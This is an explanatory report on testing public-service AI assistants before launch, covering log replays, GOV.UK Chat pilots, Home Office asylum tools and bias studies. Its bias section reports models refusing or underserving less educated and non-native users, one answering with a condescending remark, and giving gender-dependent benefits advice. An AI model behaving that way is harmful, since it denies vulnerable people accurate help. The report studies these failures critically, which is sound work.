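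The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of three models, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. Forecasts using WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are respectable given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old and about two-thirds of them contained no more than two user messages.

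The method worked worst for the behaviours most like giving wrong official advice. Sheahan and Carroll single out six categories, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and false statements about tools, that they associate with longer tasks and tool use. They report errors about 37 times as large in these six as in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their mean error of 3.6 for eight categories that include these six, so the two figures must be averaged differently. A benefits office would care more about these six categories than about the ones that WildChat predicts well.

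Even a good forecast of fabricated facts could miss wrong advice, because OpenAI counts a fabrication only when the model's own reasoning indicates that its statement is untrue. By this definition, an assistant that misreads a rule or repeats an outdated page by mistake has not fabricated anything. The marker also needs to see the model's reasoning, which companies generally do not show to outsiders. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

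### What a tax or benefits agency could replay

Agencies have records of their own that are closer to the questions their assistants will face. But people adapt their words to whoever, or whatever, they expect to read them, so none of these records is a ready-made sample of messages to a new assistant:

| Record | How people express themselves | Best use in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Searches on the agency's website | A few keywords, such as "pension credit savings" | Estimating how often each topic comes up |
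| Recordings of calls | Long and informal, with facts added as the agent asks for them | Finding out which circumstances people leave out at first |
| Logs of an older chatbot | Short typed messages, often shaped by its menus and failures | Replaying the opening messages |
| Logs of a pilot | Messages to an assistant much like the one about to launch | Replaying whole conversations |

Someone who types "pension credit savings" into a search box expects a list of pages to choose from. The words do not show whether the person has savings, wants to know the limit or has just had a claim refused. Testers who send such searches to an assistant unchanged will mostly learn how it handles vague questions.

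Callers explain more, but they are talking to someone who may have their file open. Because most calls to the Canada Revenue Agency concern the caller's own account, a random sample of 10,000 would include only about 2,000 suited to a chatbot for general questions. Testers would also have to turn speech into something a person might type. If they used a language model for this, it would probably tidy the wording and fill in missing facts, as simulated users do.

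An older chatbot's log contains typed messages, but its users had learned what the chatbot could handle. Those who wrote in slang or fragments may have given up after one bad reply. Later messages are harder to use than opening ones because they depend on the old chatbot's replies. For example, "No, the other one" makes sense only after a menu that the old chatbot displayed and a new assistant would never have shown. OpenAI hardly faced this problem because each of its models resembled the one before. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden change in what a system can do.

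Replaying the log could still reveal problems that a prepared question set would miss. Canada's older tax chatbot filed some interactions under "chit chat". Replaying a sample of these would show whether the new assistant mistakes small talk for tax questions, and whether the old one had misfiled real questions. The Canada Revenue Agency could also have replayed questions from the trial version of its generative chatbot before expanding the chatbot in November 2025.

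If the mix of topics is likely to change, an agency can adjust its forecast. Suppose a replay finds that an assistant answers 95% of questions about deadlines correctly and 75% of those about self-employment. If the old log contains four questions about deadlines for every one about self-employment, overall accuracy is 91%. If website searches suggest that the new assistant will get equal numbers of each, the forecast should be 85%. An agency cannot make this correction for topics that are missing from the log.

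Recent messages are usually the best guide, and Williams and colleagues think they would have done better to rely on them. Tax is a partial exception because the questions people ask depend on the time of year. For a launch in April, last April's messages may be more useful than this January's, provided the markers apply this year's rules.

An agency launching its first assistant has no chatbot logs to replay. It can use searches to estimate the mix of topics and the openings of calls to draft questions, but the resulting test is closer to a prepared question set than to a replay. A small pilot is the most direct way to collect real messages, and the British government has such logs from its GOV.UK Chat pilots. Even a large replay will miss the rarest failures. OpenAI uses hundreds of thousands of conversations in its replays, but does not expect them to measure anything that happens less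 than once in 200,000 messages.

### Privacy law

People write to tax and benefits offices about debts, illnesses and marriage break-ups. Under British and European data protection laws, an agency that collected these messages to answer questions needs a lawful basis for using them in tests, and the new use must be compatible with the original one. The laws are more permissive about research and statistics but still require safeguards. They also give extra protection to health information.

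Deleting names and reference numbers may not make a message anonymous. A claimant who mentions a rare disease, a village and the date of an accident can remain identifiable, in which case data protection law still applies. Deleting those details too would protect the claimant but could remove facts that the right answer depends on. Testers could instead replace them with equivalents, such as another village in the same country, and have a specialist check that the right answer stays the same.

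OpenAI used conversations only from people who had let it use their data to improve models. A benefits office would find it harder to rely on consent. Under European law, consent given to a public authority is doubtful because a person who needs its help may not feel free to refuse. People who agreed might also differ from the rest, for example by having simpler cases or trusting the office more. The office could instead rely on its legal duty to provide the service, if national law allows that, and tell users about the tests in its privacy notice.

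An agency already holds the records, so it has more options than outside researchers such as the Danish team, which had to use synthetic cases. It could run the replay on its own computers, let only authorised staff read the messages and publish only the resulting rates. If it rents a model from a company, it would also need a contract that stops the company from keeping the messages or training on them.

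An agency has to make these arrangements before the messages arrive. One that keeps users' questions only temporarily, as Canada's tax agency does, cannot replay last April's questions if it deleted them in May. It could set aside a small random sample each month, remove identifying details, and store the sample with a copy of that month's guidance until the next system is ready for testing.

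## Pilots with real users

In a pilot, a limited number of real people ask an assistant their own questions. The agency decides in advance what to measure and keeps the option of not launching. Unlike a replay, a pilot shows how people react to the assistant's replies. Its main weakness is that participants may differ from the people who use the assistant after launch.

### What counts as a pilot

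In a usability test, researchers set the tasks and watch people attempt them. They may find that users overlook a button, but they don't learn what those people would have asked the assistant if left to choose their own tasks.

Developers who call a product a "beta" are telling users that they expect to change it, not that they might withdraw it. The whole GOV.UK app is still a beta, according to the Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025). In August 2026 that page still described GOV.UK Chat as a "new experimental AI tool", five months after all the app's users got access to it. New York City called its business chatbot a pilot while anyone could use it.

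In August 2026, Singapore's government was also beta testing a chatbot meant to make official information easier to find. GovTech (the government's technology agency) and the Public Service Division said that it would not replace helplines or officers who speak to the public, as CNA reported in *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). Whether such a test is a pilot depends on what officials measure and whether they could withdraw the chatbot. Keeping helplines open lets officials count how many people ring about a question the chatbot has just answered.

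In an outside audit, a body that neither built nor bought the assistant puts its own questions to it, as Canada's auditor general did with the tax chatbot. Auditors have less reason to mark leniently, but they still use a prepared set of questions.

A good way to judge a pilot is to ask whether a bad result could have stopped the launch. This is more likely if the pilot had an end date, the pass mark was set in advance, and the launch decision came after the results.

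### The 2023 trial of GOV.UK Chat

In July 2023, the Government Digital Service built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write answers. The team tested it in five phases of a couple of weeks each and, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), evaluated the data after each phase before deciding what to do next. The first three phases were internal and included "red teaming", in which colleagues from across government tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users took part in the fourth phase, and the team invited 1,000 to the fifth.

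Of the 157 people who answered the survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts who marked a sample of answers were less impressed. Overall, the answers fell short of the accuracy that GOV.UK requires, and in a few cases the system presented false information as fact, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. The system failed to answer some questions because the relevant page was too long for it to process.

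The team held back the prototype because of its poor accuracy, then changed the system and ran another pilot a year later. It published neither a pass mark nor an accuracy figure for the trial, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the prototype fell.

As in the Canadian trials of AI Answers, user ratings alone would have been a poor guide. In the survey after the 2025 pilot, 73% of users found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. The figures were almost the same in 2023, although the team had judged that version too inaccurate and considered the 2025 version ready for the public.

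### The web and app pilots

The second trial began in November 2024 and was for people who use GOV.UK to run a business. The Government Digital Service put links on selected business pages and admitted people from a waiting list (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). It expected to need four weeks to collect enough data. The system now used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and specialists from the tax authority, HMRC, helped score its answers during development. In all, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions.

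The third trial took place in the GOV.UK app in October 2025. The team recruited 641 people through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unreleased apps. These users asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the science and technology department's public record of the tool, gives a limit of 2,000 users, who would lose access when the trial ended.

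The Government Digital Service used eleven methods across the two pilots:

| Pilot | Method | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Remote usability tests, each with five timed tasks | 99 tests |
| Web | Diaries kept for one week, plus 30 hours of video interviews and observation | 15 people |
| Web | Survey, plus a review of the respondents' questions | 576 responses, 2,135 questions |
| Web | Manual scoring of answers | 419 conversations, 1,084 question-and-answer pairs |
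| Web | Analysis of users' paths through the service | 4,764 journeys |
| Web | Close reading | 29 conversations |
| App | Analysis of usage | 641 users |
| App | Review of answer quality | 1,338 questions within the assistant's remit |
| App | Feedback on four answer speeds and three ways of displaying answers | 144 people |
| App | Observation of users from three segments | 12 people |
| App | Survey | 45 responses |

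Some of these methods, though not the 99 usability tests, measure what people do with their own questions. The close reading and the diaries can explain why a conversation went wrong, but they cover too few cases to show how often that happens.

Accuracy, the share of answers that met the government's content standards, rose from 76% in the team's earliest benchmark to 90%. The team credits its data scientists and better models. But the questions had also changed, since the web pilot was about business and the 90% figure covers all topics. The team used both experts and automated tools to assess answers, but does not say how many answers the 90% is based on or how many of those a person checked.

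In the app pilot, the team reviewed 1,338 questions within the assistant's remit. If the 88% answer rate and 90% accuracy applied to these questions, about 160 got no answer, about 120 got an answer below the standard and about 1,060 got an accurate one. The team doesn't say whether the pilot's other 1,332 questions fell outside the remit or weren't reviewed. If most fell outside it, the 88% applies to only about half of the questions people typed.

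Across the two pilots, the team also counted 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful reply, about one for every 52 questions, and reports that its safeguards stopped them all. This is good evidence that the safeguards work against common tricks, but 508 straight failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 170. The team could also count only the attempts it recognised. According to DSIT's record, security testers found the assistant resilient but would not guarantee that every future attempt would fail.

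### What real users revealed

In the web pilot, some people got no answer because GOV.UK Chat could not confidently answer their questions as phrased. The team responded by having the assistant ask clarifying questions. A test set written by officials would probably have contained few of these phrasings, because officials know the terms that the guidance uses.

Some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, but GOV.UK Chat has no access to personal files and tells people not to enter personal information. Readers sought similar help in comments under the team's blog posts. Under the launch announcement, one gave a passport number and a visa application number and asked staff to find out why an electronic visa would not link to an account. Under the post about the pilots, another asked about a discount on a council tax bill. Neither was using the assistant, but both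 treated a text box on a government website as a way to reach someone who could deal with their case. An accuracy score leaves such people out if it covers only questions that published guidance can answer. The team hopes eventually to pass users to departments' customer support from within the chat.

Some users in the 2023 trial also dismissed the risk of errors because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes more specific misunderstandings found in later research. Some people believed that answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, or that answers would be wrong only if they had worded their question badly. Others expected to spot any mistake themselves. The crown logo also made the tool seem more trustworthy.

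At the same accuracy rate, an assistant does less harm if users check every answer against the linked page than if they assume that the government's assistant cannot be wrong and act on its errors. The designers tried a short warning on the start page and then a separate page before the chat, but neither worked well enough. They settled on a series of timed messages that users had to acknowledge. Just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be inaccurate, many more than in earlier tests, although those tests had asked about it slightly differently. The 80% figure may not hold for the app, which has a shorter introduction, and users who understand that an answer may be wrong may still not check it.

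Users found the average wait of 10.7 seconds acceptable, but they were more satisfied when the team simulated shorter waits. The team had accepted slower answers for the sake of accuracy. An agency that later switched to a faster, less accurate model could therefore get higher ratings for worse answers.

The pilots give only modest evidence that the assistant improves on what citizens already had. The 2023 trial did not compare it with GOV.UK's search engine because the team considered the existing measures unsuitable. According to DSIT's record, research during the web pilot found GOV.UK Chat faster and easier than browsing the site but only "comparable" to using its search engine. Users found it a better way to start exploring a topic, because it can combine several pages in one answer.

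### From pilot to public release

GOV.UK Chat had political backing before the app pilot started, as the prime minister had chosen it in July 2025 as one of the government's "AI Exemplars". In December, the Government Digital Service announced that it would release the assistant on the basis of the two pilots. It published the results in March 2026, ten days before the release.

A bad result could still have stopped the launch. ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reported that a wider release could follow if the web pilot went well, and access to the app version was due to end after four weeks unless officials decided otherwise. But the team published no pass mark for either pilot, so outsiders can't tell how bad a result would have stopped the launch. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the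 assessment of GOV.UK Chat included "independent evaluation", but she did not name the evaluator in that answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

On 26 March 2026 the team made GOV.UK Chat available to all users of the app without publicity, to see how people used the assistant and whether the safeguards worked. The official launch followed on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot.

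This is the only official statement on whether the pilot figures held, and it contains no figures. It leaves unclear whether "performance" means accuracy, the answer rate, speed or all of them. The team also gave no live accuracy rate when it wrote about the assistant's design in August. It uses software to flag possible problems in live conversations for people to review, but the flagged conversations are not a random sample, so an accuracy rate can't be calculated from them alone.

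The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people who cannot afford an adviser, tested the released assistant in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the assistant gave a good answer when asked whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would be due. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a large sum.

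Another answer was harder to mark. Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment, which people with a total taxable income above £35,000 must repay. The assistant began with a firm "No" and later suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold. The "No" is right if the pension is their only income, but may be wrong if they have other income. A marker might pass the answer for mentioning the threshold, or fail it because many people will stop reading after the first sentence.

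LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax questions was below 90%, but it gave no score and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both results could be right, since accuracy could average 90% across all topics and still be lower for tax. But tax was one of the three subjects people asked about most after the unpublicised release, along with driving and benefits.

In late November 2026, GOV.UK Chat was still available only in the app. The team had planned to start testing it on the GOV.UK website later in 2026, but the Government Digital Service's published roadmap, *GOV.UK app*, lists no website release. It lists a redesign for March 2027 that will guide users to more complete answers and begin to display them within seconds. The team will need new measurements for that version because the pilots tested a different one.

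### Who took part and who was missing

Selection bias is the error that arises when the people in a test differ from those the forecast is about. Each GOV.UK Chat trial selected its users differently. The 2023 trial included only invited users. The web pilot included business users who noticed a link and were willing to join a waiting list. The app pilot was open only to people who tested the app on Apple devices, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice, so it excluded Android users.

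The published totals show that the participants were unusually active:

| Group | Users | Questions | Questions per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pilot, everyone | 10,136 | 23,838 | 2.4 |
| Web pilot, people who answered the survey | 576 | 2,135 | 3.7 |
| App pilot | 641 | 2,670 | 4.2 |
| App, first seven weeks after release | about 7,800 | about 15,000 | 1.9 |

In four weeks, app testers asked more than twice as many questions per person as ordinary app users did in up to seven weeks. Volunteers may be more curious, or may feel obliged to test the assistant thoroughly. A forecast based on the app pilot would have overestimated demand per user by a factor of about two. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. Practised users may word questions more clearly, which would make the pilot's accuracy too high, or they may probe for weaknesses with harder questions, which would make it too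 low.

A little algebra shows why a bigger pilot does not solve the problem. Let P be the accuracy for people like the participants, N the accuracy for everyone else who will use the assistant, and r the share of all users who are like the participants. If everyone asks the same number of questions, overall accuracy is rP + (1 − r)N. The pilot measures P, so its error is:

P − [rP + (1 − r)N] = (1 − r)(P − N)

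Suppose that the assistant is right 90% of the time for people like the testers, who make up a tenth of users, and 84% of the time for everyone else. Its accuracy across all users is then 84.6%, so the pilot's figure is on average 5.4 points too high. Recruiting ten times as many testers of the same kind would reduce random error but leave this bias unchanged. To reduce the bias, the pilot has to include people from the other 90% of users.

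Surveys add further selection because not all users respond. Only 45 of the app pilot's 641 users did, and the published 73% and 64% match 33 and 29 of those 45. With nothing known about the other 596, the share of all users who found the assistant useful could be anywhere from 5% (33 of 641) to 98% (629 of 641). The real share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the survey results don't exclude either one. In the web pilot, survey respondents had asked over 60% more questions each than non-respondents, which suggests that most respondents were people who had found some reason to keep using the assistant.

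Relying on volunteers is not always a flaw in a pilot, because people also choose whether to use a launched assistant, and a forecast of its behaviour should cover only those who would. Bias arises when joining the pilot is harder than using the finished service. Joining a waiting list or installing test software, for example, takes more effort than opening a chat in an app already on the phone. An agency could avoid much of this bias by showing the assistant, in the form it intends to launch, to a random 1% of visitors to its website. The months after GOV.UK Chat's unpublicised release came close to this for app users.

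Even that release reached a narrow group. Civil Service World reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users around the time of the official launch, and that they had to opt in to use the chat. About 1.4% of them had tried it by mid-May. People without a smartphone cannot use the app, and neither can those with older Android phones, because it requires Android 10 or later. Computer Weekly notes that some parts of the app are hard to reach with an external keyboard. The Government Digital Service wrote in August that the team's next improvement is to help people with little or no experience of AI ask their first question. Such people were probably rare among those who had volunteered to test an AI tool.

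More than 11 million people visit the GOV.UK website each week. If the team forecasts the assistant's behaviour there from its record in the app, it will face the same problem on a larger scale.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools used by the caseworkers who decide asylum claims, not by applicants. One summarises an applicant's interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches the department's guidance on applicants' home countries and summarises what it finds.

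Unlike the GOV.UK Chat pilots, these trials compared caseworkers who had a tool with colleagues who did not. The summary tool's trial had two eight-week phases in 2024, each with 15 caseworkers in the comparison group. The test group had 60 caseworkers in the first phase and 45 in the second. The search tool's trial ran between October and December 2024, with 50 caseworkers in the test group and 30 in the comparison group. According to caseworkers' own records, the summary tool saved 23 minutes per case in reviewing the transcript, or 32%, and the search tool saved 37 minutes. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups, but it does not give the sample's size.

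That finding about quality depends on a safeguard that existed only in the trial. Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore could not show what would happen when a caseworker received one of those summaries.

The Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers the search tool from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The campaign group, which wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, used ministers' letters and replies to freedom of information requests. It found that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed, well over twice the rate in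 the trial.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The live checks may be stricter than those in the trial, but the Home Office has not published the marking form that would show whether they are. If the checkers did not choose summaries at random, the 22% may not represent the rest. The cases may also differ, because the Home Office chose the units for its trials based on availability and warned that they might not represent the others. Whatever the cause, the 9% was a poor forecast of the failure rate in the department's own checks.

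Ministers had nevertheless cited the trial when asked about the tools' reliability. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, Home Office minister Alex Norris cited the trial's 9% and added that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries (*Asylum*, 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament). Only 26 people had answered that survey, so the 23% was six caseworkers. The second phase's survey got six replies, too few for the Home Office to use.

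The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full release, monitoring the tools continuously and evaluating them again afterwards. It set no error rate that would have prevented a release, so it is unclear whether a bad result could have stopped one. In October 2026 the Home Office said that it regularly monitored the tools and had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

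Applicants, who have the most at stake, could not report errors in the summaries in either the trial or live use. They may correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth writes that they never see the summary. If the summary omits a threat that an applicant described, a caseworker who relies on it may not notice, and so will have no reason to rate it badly. Citizens who use GOV.UK Chat at least see the answer and the link to its source.

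### Nava Labs' assistant for benefits caseworkers

Nava Labs, the charitably funded arm of an American company that builds public services, asked separately whether an assistant's answers help and whether people use them, two questions that most pilots combine. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes an assistant that explains the rules of benefit programmes using only sources the team has vetted. Its users were staff, as in the asylum trials.

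In a randomised experiment, 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions that the researchers had based on real experiences. Caseworkers who saw the assistant's answers were an estimated 40% more accurate on average, with larger gains on harder questions. Because the researchers chose at random who saw the answers, differences between keen and reluctant caseworkers cannot explain the result. But the researchers also chose the questions and showed caseworkers the answers, rather than leaving them to consult the assistant themselves.

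The pilot tested what caseworkers would do by themselves. For 14 weeks, 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County had the assistant inside a tool they already used. About 65% of them tried it, and those who did sent an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time and was highest at organisations where staff had taken an active part in training and managers kept encouraging them.

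An agency that forecast from the experiment alone would have expected too much. The benefit in daily work depends on how much the assistant helps when caseworkers consult it and how often they do so. Suppose a caseworker answers 20 questions a week and gets half of them right, and consulting the assistant raises the chance of a right answer to 70%. The expected number of right answers would rise from 10 to 14 if the caseworker consulted it on every question, but only to 10.2 if they consulted it on one. The gain from occasional use would be somewhat larger if the caseworker consulted the assistant only on the hardest questions.

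The researchers also hoped to learn whether the assistant made the work less burdensome. The results were promising but inconclusive, because the sample was small and too few people answered the final survey. They published these results along with the decline in use. The assistant was a research prototype, so they had no public launch to protect from disappointing results.

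## Testing for differences between groups

An assistant's average accuracy in a pilot may not hold for every group of users, and pilots seldom attract many volunteers who struggle with English or forms. An agency that wants to forecast how well its assistant will serve these people has to test its performance for them directly.

"Bias testing" can mean any of these:

- **Identity swap:** testers ask the same question twice and change only what the asker says about themselves.
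- **Rewording test:** testers keep the need the same and change the language, dialect, spelling or reading level.
- **Outcome comparison:** testers compare what happened to real users from different groups.

### One Pension Credit question

A 70-year-old with £14,000 in savings might ask an assistant about Pension Credit. Savings can reduce the payment but don't disqualify anyone on their own, so the answer "No, you have too much saved" is wrong whoever asks.

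In an identity swap, testers ask the assistant "I am a 70-year-old man with £14,000 in savings. Can I get Pension Credit?" and then change "man" to "woman". They repeat each version several times because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the assistant keeps telling the man to apply and the woman not to, the stated gender caused the difference. If it wrongly tells both not to apply, the swap won't reveal the error.

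Changing a personal detail should sometimes change the assistant's answer. A 50-year-old is too young for Pension Credit, and nationality or disability can affect other benefits. A benefits specialist therefore has to decide before testing which details are legally irrelevant.

In a rewording test, the question might become "i am 70, have 14 thousand save, they give me still pension money?" The search step might then find pages about the State Pension instead. An identity swap would not expose that fault, because its question uses the official term. But testers can easily drop a fact while rewording the question. If the new version leaves out the person's age, a worse answer may be due to that omission rather than the English.

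An outcome comparison would count how many of the real pensioners in each group who asked the assistant a question got a right answer or went on to claim. It picks up every cause of a gap between groups, including causes no tester thought of, but doesn't separate them. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of questions about savings and 70% of questions about time spent abroad, whoever asks. A group that asks about savings 90% of the time and time abroad the other 10% gets right answers 92.5% of the time, while a group that asks about both equally often gets them 82.5% of the time. The assistant treats the two groups alike, so the remedy is to improve its answers about time abroad. The comparison also needs real users, so an agency can make it before launch only in a pilot.

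### When only the asker changes

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, ran an identity swap on GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, varying the user's schooling, country and command of English. Of these questions, 1,000 came from science exams and 817 tested common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no biography. On the science questions, GPT-4's slight drop could have been due to chance. The largest drops were for users who had both little schooling and weak English.

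Refusals accounted for some of Claude's drop in accuracy, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues divided correct answers by all questions. Claude declined almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than anyone else. In one refusal, Claude told the user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". An agency that scores only answered questions would miss differences in refusals, so it also needs to measure how often each group gets an answer.

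Few people give a chatbot a biography of themselves, and the researchers warn that the biographies they used, many of them written by a language model, may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. The models tested are also more than two years old.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, ran a test closer to a public service. They wrote 100 questions about 50 American benefits, with one eligible and one ineligible person for each benefit, and included all the relevant facts in each question. They placed each question at the end of 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose gender, age and ethnicity were on record. Each question stayed the same across conversations, so any clue to the asker's identity had to come from the earlier conversation.

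Both models in the experiment, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were less likely to call women and non-binary people eligible than men, although the eligibility rules didn't depend on gender. The effect was small, roughly 0.05 in log-odds judging by the scale of the published chart, which would lower a 50% chance of "yes" to just under 49%. That would seldom change the answer one person gets, but if half a million women a year asked such questions, several thousand would get a different answer from the one a man would get. Kearney and colleagues measured consistency, not correctness, so their results don't show whether those different answers would be wrong.

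It is also unclear what the models reacted to. Many of the earlier conversations were about values or controversial subjects, and some users may have mentioned their gender outright. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" without access to official pages, so an assistant that looks up the rules might show a smaller gap.

The direction of a gap can depend on the set-up. *Artificial Intelligence Gives Women Lower Salary Advice* (2025), from the German university THWS, describes how its researchers gave language models profiles that were identical except for gender. The models advised women to ask for less. In the experiment by Kearney and colleagues, the models had only the earlier conversation to go on, and Llama 3 suggested slightly higher salaries to women than to men. The two teams used different models and questions, so each result may hold in its own setting, but neither would reliably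 predict the other.

Newer models may also respond differently when a prompt implies a person's identity than when it states it. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers shifted when models had to work out a person's gender and race from a puzzle instead of reading them. 12 of the 13 main models solved more than 93% of the hard puzzles, so misreading the puzzle does not explain the shift. If models are more careful when a prompt spells out someone's race, tests that only swap stated identities will underestimate the differences that real users experience.

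### Amsterdam's scores for Dutch

The City of Amsterdam uses tests of this sort to choose models. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, describe a framework that scores more than 30 models in Dutch. For gender and origin, each model makes simulated hiring decisions, and the score is the largest gap between groups in how often it favours them. For age and disability, the model answers questions about everyday situations, some of them ambiguous, and the score shows how far it leans on stereotypes. Zero is best in every column:

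| Model | Age | Disability | Gender | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

EuroLLM 22B has no measurable gap for gender or origin but one of the worst scores for disability, so a single bias score would be misleading. Across the models, bias was only weakly related to quality or price, so an agency can't assume that a more expensive model will treat people more equally.

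Samson and colleagues recommend using the scores to shortlist models. A model that favours men in a hiring exercise might still explain parking permits to everyone equally well. The questions on factual accuracy are machine translations of general-knowledge tests and don't cover Amsterdam's own rules. The city's experts cared more about inclusion than its staff did. Six of the seven experts who filled in a questionnaire gave it the highest possible mark, while the 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who responded put it well behind quality and accuracy.

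### The Austrian careers chatbot

In January 2024 the Austrian employment service, AMS, launched the Berufsinfomat, a chatbot that ran on ChatGPT and answered questions about jobs and training. AMS head Johannes Kopf presented it as quick, fully automated guidance for people of all ages (Previdelli, 2024, *Austria launches new chatbot to help job-seekers*).

Users soon found that the advice depended on who was asking. The chatbot recommended science courses to men and the humanities to women, according to the OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024). A critic told the upper house of the Austrian Parliament that it had suggested philosophy or design to a young woman, technology to a man and creative work to a gay man. The newspaper Der Standard concluded within a day that the service had ignored ChatGPT's known tendency towards prejudice. Lindner, Holzleitner and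 Kucharowits quoted that passage in *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI*, a parliamentary question to the labour minister.

Thomas Mader, who heads the service's careers information and research unit, explained the failure in an interview that AMS published in June 2026. The service had built the chatbot to answer mainly from its own databases of occupations and courses, but could not entirely stop the model from drawing on its general knowledge, which included stereotypes. Retrieval-augmented generation offers limited protection against such stereotypes because the model still selects which occupations to mention, even if every occupation in the database is described correctly.

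It is less clear what the service had tested. According to a minister's answer to the Austrian Parliament (2024), it had received bills for €275,160 by the end of 2023, including €74,880 from the developer, GoodGuys, for a proof of concept and related work. A proof of concept need not include a test for bias. Mader mentions no such test before the launch and does not say whether the service looked for stereotypes and missed them or did not look for them at all.

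An identity swap would have taken little effort. Testers could have taken 100 questions such as "I like maths and working with people. What could I train as?", asked each one as a man and as a woman, and compared the share of technical occupations in the suggestions. Marking the answers for accuracy would not have revealed a difference, because engineering and design are both reasonable replies. The swap is also realistic in German, because ordinary nouns often reveal gender. For example, a boy asking about training will call himself a "Schüler" and a girl will call herself a "Schülerin".

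By July 2025 the service had redesigned the chatbot and made "enhancements to reduce gender-bias related issues", according to the OECD's *Berufsinfomat* (2025). Mader says staff now hold monthly meetings about its content and analyse negative feedback. Neither account gives a rate before or after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the advice improved. Feedback is also a weak way to catch this fault, because a young woman who gets a list of design courses sees only her own list, which may look sensible, and has no reason to complain.

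### The same need in weaker English

Poole-Dayan and colleagues varied who was asking but kept the question the same, whereas people who know less English also word their questions differently. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) examined this in 34 models with downloadable weights. It is the closest recent follow-up, although it does not repeat the earlier experiment.

The researchers took requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into English at different levels of skill. The levels ran from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on five aspects: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). A language model then graded the replies to these translations out of five. It also saw a clean translation of each request, so it could judge the reply against what the user had meant. An agency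 could give its own markers a clean version too, since a marker who sees only the garbled request may misread it and pass a reply that answers the wrong question.

Better English generally brought better replies. Each extra level on one aspect of English, such as vocabulary or grammar, raised reply quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points, so moving from the lowest level to the highest would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and grammar.

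The effect of content is hard to interpret. A request that scores low on content may contain less information, and people who checked 100 translations gave them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. All the tasks involved writing, such as drafting a message or a story, and the marker's grades agreed only moderately with people's. The experiment is good evidence that wording affects quality, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate for benefits advice. It also tested only the first reply. An assistant that asks for the missing fact might close the gap, though the user would have to do extra work.

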